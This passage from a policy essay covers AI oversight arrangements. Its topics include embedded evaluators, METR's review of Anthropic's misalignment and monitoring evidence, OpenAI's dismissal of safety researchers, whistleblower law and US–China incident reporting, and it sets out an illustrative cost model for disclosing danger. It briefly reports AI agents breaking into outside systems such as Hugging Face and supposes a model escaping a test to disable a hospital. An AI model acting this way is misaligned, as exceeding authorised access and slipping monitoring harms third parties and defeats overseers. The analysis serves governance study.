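| **Duration** | Continuing | Continuing | Four months |
| **Publication** | Findings normally stay confidential | METR publishes, subject to narrow redactions | Two public reports, subject to redactions |
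| **Power to order changes** | Yes, through the regulator | None | None |

OpenAI's programme is useful but falls short of what Altman promised. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and reached the same conclusion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

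Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where the evidence is incomplete.

### Whom evaluators may tell, who pays them and who can remove them

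Suppose METR had a team embedded in company A, on terms like those it has with Anthropic, and the team learned that the fictional model Kestrel could break into well-defended networks. The team could publish its view of the risk once A had made any permitted redactions. Warning company B privately would be much harder, since at Anthropic even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

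METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to notice the same fault in two rivals' models. But each company gives METR access on the condition of confidentiality, which also makes it difficult to connect the two cases. Removing names, as NASA does, would help less because there are so few developers.

Developers have some reason to insist on secrecy. They fear that evaluators could carry valuable knowledge to competitors, and they have discussed having their employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The evaluator METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

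METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no developer can easily cut off its funding. But developers give it free use of their models, and it cannot evaluate a company properly without access to it. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR meets the financial criterion more comfortably than the operational one.

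Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer that disliked a report could let the agreement lapse, though this would cause it some embarrassment. In November Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. Under such a law, a company could still pick a lenient evaluator unless somebody else made the appointment.

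### The White House accord

The US government has so far left these choices to the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

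1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

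The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. It sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers gives a government agency a role, so an auditor who found a serious danger would report it to the board of the company that hired them.

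Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord has had some influence, since OpenAI presented its November programme partly as a way to keep the commitments it made there. But it gives signatories no immunity for what an auditor might find, and states no penalty for developers that ignore it.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

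METR's 20 October review shows what an outsider can learn from confidential documents. It concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic recruited them before it announced embedded access, and it kept the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

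The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had also argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. The reviewers found this argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

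The reviewers had confidential access to the internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and Anthropic let them say so publicly.

This is encouraging evidence that a developer will tolerate criticism from someone who has read its private files. The evidence would be stronger if the main conclusion had been that the risk was high, because that would have tested whether Anthropic would use its veto, especially while it was preparing to sell shares.

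Readers also had to trust METR's description of evidence they could not see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that this is a poor basis for safety standards because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Without agreed rules like those accountants use to check a company's books, AI evaluators mostly have to rely on judgement, and other experts need to see the evidence to tell whether that judgement is sound.

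The problem was more visible in November, when METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, but Anthropic removed much of the detail. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the acceleration would show others how to go faster, increasing the danger.

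METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That makes the October review less reassuring. If the models were safe in July mainly because they were not capable enough to be dangerous, faster progress means the risk will not stay low for long.

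### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. They made their case publicly on 8 October, and OpenAI responded at length the next day.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reprinted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

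Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their joint letter, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

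OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

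Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement without knowing what the three researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi describes following outside commentators, most of whom believed the researchers but had not seen the evidence either. The article quotes Korbak saying, before he lost his job, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so, so OpenAI had evidently tolerated some public criticism.

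Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but this did not happen. Two weeks later METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that it had run with Redwood Research, and in November METR became one of the four assessors.

This case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's staff are willing to escalate concerns. Nobody has counted the concerns they raised before and after October, and staff who decided to keep quiet are unlikely to disclose it. Some do seem to have spoken up earlier. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the problem lay with the executives who received the warnings. According to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who had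 led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned publicly around the same time because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough.

The dismissals could still discourage staff even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Employees whose jobs include talking to evaluators need to know exactly what they are allowed to say, and the public dispute has made that less clear, so the safest choice for them is to share less.

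### Legal protection for employees

California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and it separately protects employees who disclose concerns, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. They may disclose that their employer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe this, even if they turn out to be wrong.

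The law also protects only disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. A developer may not retaliate against an employee for such a disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever uses it.

METR is not on that list, so SB 53 probably would not help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for sharing confidential information with METR. The law might help him if OpenAI dismissed him for warning his managers, provided that his warnings were specific enough. He would first have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

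Confidentiality agreements bind employees who want to approach a journalist, an evaluator or another developer. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and training a dangerous model may not be illegal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors across the AI industry who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. It would still not protect a private warning to METR. Protected workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not remove these rights by contract.

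### Letting evaluators in and going outside

A company that invites evaluators in can choose people it trusts, protect its secrets and fix a problem before the public hears about it. This arrangement is fairly close to the confidential advice that a safe harbour would offer, but without immunity or privilege.

An employee who reports a concern outside the company can reveal what it would never have shown an evaluator, but may lose their career and may see only part of the problem. The official who receives the report may also be the company's opponent in court. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Taking a concern to his office is a much bigger step than asking for advice, because it gives evidence to a potential plaintiff.

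The Peach Bottom nuclear plant needed scrutiny from both outside inspectors and its own staff. INPO's inspectors saw the plant's decline, but people in the control room exposed the sleeping operators. An AI evaluator likewise needs employees who will point out what is missing from the official documents.

OpenAI's terms make it difficult for employees to raise concerns with Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who feared managers would have little reason to make contact. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, which would remove that obstacle. Congress or California could also add qualified evaluators to the list of people whom employees may lawfully tell, and require the evaluators to protect trade secrets.

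## International bodies: proposals since 2023 and the US–China incident channel

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no access to developers in China, and a California law cannot stop those developers. An international body could in principle pass warnings between rival countries and set the same conditions for a pause in each. Researchers have proposed several such bodies since 2023, most of them focused on one or two of a safe harbour's functions. Governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

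### Four institutions and a "safe space"

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible institutions. The group included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on about the technology's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
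- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, much as CERN brings physicists together.

If company A, the fictional developer of Kestrel, wanted advice about its model's hacking skills, the AI Safety Project would be the natural place to ask, because its researchers would already be studying such problems. They could try to reproduce A's result and suggest safeguards. But Ho and colleagues warn that the project might struggle to get enough access to models and could draw safety researchers away from AI companies. Because the project's purpose is research, A would still need separate assurances about who could see a bad result.

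A could also ask the Governance Organization how to meet a safety standard. But if the same organisation checked compliance, A would be admitting a problem to its own inspector. That conflict led the FAA to have NASA collect pilots' safety reports. A national regulator applying the international standard would presumably issue any order to stop work.

The United Nations University, the UN's research arm, published a more modest plan in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023). They argued that the UN lacks the technical capacity to regulate advanced AI and should focus on building agreement about norms. They recommended "safe spaces for high-trust skill and knowledge transfer" between developers and regulators. They also wanted companies to submit their safety plans to international scrutiny and the UN to advocate halting dangerous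 research.

A could describe Kestrel in such a safe space, which would help the officials present understand the danger. But the space is meant to educate regulators, not to protect a company that admits a problem, and nobody would have to act on what they heard. The review of company plans could do more to support a pause if reviewers asked each developer in advance what it would do if a system failed a test. A would then find it harder to change its mind once a valuable model was at stake.

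### The UN scientific panel

The UN has since created something close to the first of the four institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual assessment of existing research. The panel's mandate excludes military uses. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026, although the panel includes both American and Chinese scientists.

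The panel does not investigate incidents or take confidential reports, and an annual assessment would come too late to warn B about Kestrel. It could be more useful for settling definitions. Governments that want to exchange warnings must first agree on which abilities are dangerous and what counts as a near miss, and each may accept an answer from a mixed group of scientists more readily than one from the other government. If a reporting body existed, the panel could also study its de-identified cases and publish general lessons.

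### Treaties that would stop development

A treaty could go further and let an international body order a pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and puts forward a Conditional AI Safety Treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies like the one in the UK, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

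Under this treaty, A would already be dealing with an institute when it discovered what Kestrel could do. A could report the finding early, and the institute could run its own tests. If the network then ordered A to stop, the network could also tell the auditors examining B's model what to look for. B would face the same test as A but would not have to stop just because A had.

Governments launched a network of safety institutes in November 2024. It has no such powers, and China does not belong to it.

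The harder problem is deciding when a risk is unacceptable. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should instead have to provide positive evidence of safety.

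The burden of proof would affect whether A came forward. If the institute had to prove that Kestrel was dangerous, A could report it and keep training it during the dispute. If A had to prove that Kestrel was safe, an ambiguous test result could stop its work for months, so A might prefer not to run the test.

Other proposals would halt the most advanced work without waiting for a model to fail. They mostly define that work by the number of computing operations used in training:

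| Proposal | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ operations | Regulation |
| | 10²⁴ operations | Only a single multinational consortium may develop models |
| Bilge | 10²³ operations | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations | Nobody may develop models |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | "Unacceptable risk" | Nobody may develop models until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |

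Bilge's upper limit is a quarter of the threshold in California's SB 53, so it would outlaw every model that the Californian law covers. This would solve A's competitive problem, since B would have to stop too. It would also give A a strong reason to hide Kestrel, because reporting the model would mean admitting to training it illegally. A general halt would therefore need its own safe harbour, perhaps leniency for a developer that reports a violation and hands over the model.

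### What the United States and China agreed

None of these treaties exists, and the two countries with the most advanced developers have struggled even to discuss the risks. After a first high-level conversation in California in 2023, American officials travelled to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to make progress on an emergency channel. The Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and raised US export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

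In September the two countries' trade negotiators held a first dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in 秦's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American wording comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

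| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Next meeting** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

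The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. Both describe a promise to create a channel between governments. Neither defines an incident, names the offices at each end, sets a deadline for a warning or mentions companies. Stephen Wu, founder of an investment fund, identified the first two gaps as the real questions in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

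Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in at a Chinese company like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face would count under Triolo's description but might not under Chan's.

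### The November dialogue

US and Chinese negotiators had little time in September and left the details for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天. The commentary called for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the dialogue would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents and let the countries compare how they test models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent announced that they had agreed on a different matter, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according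 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave the 27th as the date of the next AI dialogue in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese business news site 财新网, still described the dialogue as a future event. In early December, public reports did not make clear whether the dialogue had taken place or whether anyone could yet use the channel.

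Abiri wanted the two governments to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system. That would help a safe harbour more than the channel alone, because companies can report only the dangers they have looked for.

### How a developer's warning would reach the other government

Suppose A's agents escape from a test and disable the computers of a hospital in Shanghai. When A finds out, it cannot use the channel itself, so it has to tell American officials and hope they use it.

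No federal law specifically requires A to report such an incident. If the outage threatened patients' lives, SB 53 would require A to alert an authority such as the police. State officials could pass a report to Washington, where someone would have to decide whether it was serious enough for the channel. Officials in Beijing would then have to find the hospital. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to handle the messages.

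Delay in reporting an incident could itself be dangerous. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A delay like OpenAI's in telling Australia about its agent's intrusion would leave Chinese investigators to reach their own conclusions about the Shanghai hospital.

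The channel would give A none of the protections of a safe harbour. American officials would decide whether to name the company, and both governments could use what they learned against it. The simplest improvement would be for each country to let developers report to a technical office at its own end of the channel, with a promise about how officials may use the report. Triolo suggested that existing AI safety institutions could staff these offices.

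Kestrel would probably never come up in the US–China channel, because it has not caused an incident and the US government would be reluctant to tell China what an American model could do to computer networks. After the September summit, Trump said of sharing AI with China, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out slowing down, so A could not expect the channel to help it arrange a pause.

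### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Governments have built a fuller system for nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a treaty organisation founded in 1957, is one of three bodies that Ho and colleagues list as comparisons for their Governance Organization.

Its rules on notification date from the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Governments then negotiated two treaties within five months.

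The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a radioactive release has happened, or is likely, and could affect safety in another country. The government where the accident occurred must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where, and then keep them informed. Recipients may use the information freely, except what the notifying government provides in confidence.

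An AI version of the nuclear treaty might require notification when a model has escaped its developer's control and could reach computers abroad. Because the nuclear treaty also covers releases that are likely but have not happened, a similar rule for AI could have applied in late May 2026, when OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The AI rule would be harder to enforce because, while the Swedish plant could measure Soviet fallout, a government may be unable to tell that an intruder in its networks is an American company's AI agent.

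Under the second treaty, on assistance, a country facing a nuclear emergency can ask other governments or the IAEA for experts and equipment. The country must protect confidential information and give the helpers immunity from its courts for what they do on the mission, although some governments opted out of parts of this when they joined. AI has no equivalent, so if A lost control of Kestrel and only B had the skills to help, B would risk being sued for making things worse.

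The IAEA also handles less urgent information. It runs a confidential system with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which national coordinators report unusual events at power plants so that others can learn from them. It also sends experts to review how a plant operates when a government requests it. Their report normally becomes public after 90 days unless the government objects. The agency's statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets they learn at work.

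Together, these arrangements provide advice, reporting and emergency help, which is most of what a safe harbour would do. But nuclear plant operators generally take part through their governments, so an AI body built like the IAEA would do little to reassure a developer afraid of its own government. Operators that wanted direct contact with one another founded WANO.

The IAEA cannot shut down a dangerous reactor. It has stronger powers over nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report violators to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, so a similar procedure for AI would be weakest against these two countries, where it would matter most.

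### Four legal forms

An international safe harbour could be a treaty organisation like the IAEA, a network of national institutes, a private association or a bilateral channel.

| Form | Can a developer approach it? | Protection for a report | Power to order a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty organisation** | Only if the treaty allows it | Immunity from courts and protected archives | If governments grant it |
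| **Network of national institutes** | Yes, through its own institute | Depends on each country's law | Depends on each country's law, unless a treaty adds to it |
| **Private association** | Yes, usually as a member | Contracts between members | None beyond what members accept |
| **Bilateral channel** | No, only through its government | At the governments' discretion | None |

A private association would be the easiest for developers to set up and use, but it could face antitrust claims if it arranged a pause. A network of institutes would let A talk to officials in its own country who understand the technology, but A's report would have only as much protection as the least careful country that received it gave it.

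The treaty organisation has the strongest legal protection. Governments usually grant such bodies immunity from lawsuits and make their archives inviolable, so courts and police may not search the archives or demand documents from them. The UN has had both protections under a 1946 convention. American law lets the president extend similar protections to other international organisations that the country has joined. In 2019 the Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that this law gives organisations only the limited immunity that foreign governments have, so people can sue them over some commercial activities, although a treaty can grant broader immunity.

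This would prevent someone injured by Kestrel from getting A's report out of the organisation's files. It would not protect the copy on A's own computers, or the test results behind it. For that, A would need a privilege in national law, like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act now before Congress. The organisation's immunity might also prevent A from suing if a member of staff leaked the report.

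Export controls are a less obvious problem. The United States restricts the export of some sensitive technology, and showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen counts as an export even if the meeting takes place in California. An international body would employ many foreign citizens, so A might need a licence before explaining to them how Kestrel attacks networks or what information it can produce about making biological weapons.

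The rules already exempt information shared to fix a software flaw or respond to a cyberattack from the controls on hacking technology. Another exception lets American companies send items to the IAEA for its official inspections. A safe harbour for AI would need a similar exception before it opened, because a developer with an urgent warning could not wait weeks for a licence.

### Espionage, delay and distrust

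Even with a licence, A would worry about spies. Staff from rival countries would learn what the leading models can do and where their safeguards fail, and any government's hackers could use a description of an unpatched software flaw.

The best answer is to send the body less information. A warning about Kestrel could explain what the model did and how to contain it, while A kept the model and the details of its training. The maker of the vulnerable software could get the flaw report first and fix the flaw before the warning went out. If inspectors had to examine the model, they could do so on A's premises, and governments could reject individual inspectors, as they can with the IAEA. Some risk would remain, because other developers who learned that a rival's model has an ability would know it is achievable.

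International organisations are also slow. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in 1953, and it opened four years later. AI changes much faster than nuclear reactors, and Ho and colleagues doubted that an international body could keep its standards up to date. But the notification treaty took effect in October 1986, six months after Chernobyl. Governments moved that fast because they were adding a narrow duty to an organisation that already existed. For AI, this favours starting with notification and only later adding standards and powers to halt development.

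Distrust is the most serious obstacle, because each government suspects that the other's safety proposals are meant to hold it back. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that China tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Trump said of China in September, "They want to stop our progress." In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US–China relations allow.

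These attitudes make an international pause very unlikely for now, but they are a weaker reason not to share warnings. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA when it was founded, and they set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Both had reason to want to know when an incident was an accident, even if they didn't trust each other's intentions. A notice about escaped agents would not require the United States or China to slow its research.

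A harder problem is that one side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thought an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would give both governments practice and show whether the channel worked before they needed it in an emergency.

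## What the cases share and when a developer would report

Arrangements in aviation, nuclear power and AI make very different promises to those who report a danger:

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who receives the report | Protection | What becomes public | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NASA's aviation system** | Pilots and other aviation workers | NASA | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Lessons and selected reports, without names | The FAA and other regulators |
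| **INPO and WANO** | Nuclear operators, through inspections | INPO or WANO | Confidentiality | Very little | National regulators |
| **Coordinated pausing with a common auditor** (proposed) | The auditor | Other developers | Whatever the contracts provide | Not settled | The auditor, under the contracts |
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Member companies | Other members | Confidentiality | Occasional general updates | Each developer |
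| **SAFE** (draft) | Member companies | SAFE | Confidentiality | Preliminary reports, where appropriate | Each company |
| **State and EU laws** | Developers | State offices or EU and national authorities | Confidentiality rules | In California, a yearly summary without names | The developer, though the EU can keep a model off its market |
| **METR at Anthropic** | METR's evaluators | Anthropic and the public | Narrow redactions | METR's findings | Anthropic |
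| **US–China channel** (announced) | Each government | The other government | None announced | Not settled | Nobody, through the channel |

Only NASA's system gives reporters any immunity. The AI arrangements mostly offer secrecy, which protects a developer until somebody leaks the report, a court demands it or an affected company speaks up. The strongest protection for AI developers exists only in a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would keep a developer's report out of court.

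Aviation and nuclear power each have one body that takes confidential reports of problems and another that can stop work. An AI developer can send a warning to several places, but in the United States it usually decides for itself whether to stop work.

The arrangements also differ in who learns from a report. Any pilot can read the lessons NASA publishes, while the Frontier Model Forum shares its warnings among six companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, found it unclear how members were using the Forum's agreement. The Forum's later updates only partly clarify this.

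### The cost of silence and the cost of reporting

Suppose company A has discovered that Kestrel, its fictional unreleased model, can break into well-defended networks, and nobody outside A knows. A can keep quiet and continue, or it can report to a safe harbour and pause. If A cared only about its own costs, it would compare two sums:

- Silence costs q(F + H).
- Reporting costs D + (1 − s)L + rR − B.

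| Symbol | Meaning | Example ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| **q** | Chance that outsiders discover the danger if A stays silent | 0.2, then 0.1 |
| **F** | Penalty for concealing it | 100 |
| **H** | A's liability for harm if the concealed danger comes to light | 400 |
| **D** | Cost of delaying Kestrel, including ground lost to rivals | 60 |
| **L** | Liability that a report would bring without protection | 300 |
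| **s** | Share of L that the safe harbour removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all) | 0 or 1 |
| **rR** | Chance of a leak (r) times the loss it would cause (R) | 20 |
| **B** | Value of the help A receives | 10 |

These values are fictional, since nobody has measured them for a real developer. They give the following results:

| Situation | Silence | Reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2, no protection | 100 | 370 | Silence |
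| q = 0.2, full protection | 100 | 70 | Reporting |
| q = 0.1, full protection | 50 | 70 | Silence |
| q = 0.1, full protection and a matched pause | 50 | 30 | Reporting |

In the first row, A's expected loss is 0.2 × (100 + 400) = 100 if it stays silent and 60 + 300 + 20 − 10 = 370 if it reports. A would stay silent unless it thought the chance of discovery was at least 74%. Full protection removes the 300 and lowers the loss from reporting to 70, which is less than the loss from staying silent.

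Partial protection may have no effect on whether a developer reports. If the chance of discovery is 20%, A would report only if the safe harbour removed at least 90% of the liability. If it removed half, reporting would still cost 220. This is a problem for any promise from a single authority. California, for example, cannot waive a European fine or a customer's lawsuit.

When the chance of discovery falls to 10%, even full protection doesn't make reporting the better choice for A, because A still loses 60 by delaying Kestrel. In a matched pause, rivals with similar models stop too, so A falls less far behind. If that cuts the loss from delay to 20, A loses 30 by reporting and 50 by staying silent.

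A matched pause requires somebody to tell the rivals why they should stop, which could make leaks more likely. If that doubled the expected loss from leaks to 40, a developer would expect to lose as much by reporting as by staying silent, and the benefit of the pause would disappear.

Governments could also make staying silent more expensive. At a 10% chance of discovery, with full protection but no matched pause, the penalty for concealment would have to rise from $100 million to $300 million for reporting to cost no more than silence. The EU's maximum fine would be more than enough if A were a large company and had to report Kestrel, but California's would make little difference. Raising the chance of discovery to 14% would have the same effect at the original penalty.

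Private arrangements can also change a developer's incentive to report. A developer might forfeit a refundable bond if it concealed a danger, which would add to F. It might pay less for insurance, as well-rated nuclear plants do, if it reported the danger, which would add to B.

### What the calculation leaves out

Managers may report a danger because they think it is right. Staff may also threaten to resign or go to the authorities, which gives managers another reason to act and makes discovery more likely. Under the formula, Anthropic would probably have stayed silent in July 2026, when its victims had noticed nothing. It came forward, whether on principle or in the hope of credit, and the formula omits both motives.

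A more serious omission is any harm to the public beyond what A would have to pay for. If thieves stole Kestrel and did $10 billion of damage with it, and courts made A pay $400 million, H would leave out the other $9.6 billion. A could therefore save money by staying silent even when that would be terrible for everyone else. This is a strong argument for making some reports compulsory, even with a generous safe harbour.

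The formula also assumes that A already knows about the danger. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes why a company might prefer not to look for problems. An internal investigation creates documents that opponents can demand in court, and an unhappy employee may pass the results to a regulator. A developer with the same fears could run fewer tests, which would leave it with nothing to report and the public no safer.

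### Kaplow and Shavell's theory

The comparison of confession with the risk of getting caught comes from the economics of law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that people will report their own harmful acts if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a hidden violation carries a $100 million fine and regulators find one in five such violations, a company will report as long as confessing costs $20 million or less.

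Such a discount need not encourage violations. The company expects to lose $20 million whether it confesses or risks being caught, so breaking the rule is no more attractive than before. Regulators save money because they no longer have to search for companies that have confessed. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they swap an uncertain loss for a known one.

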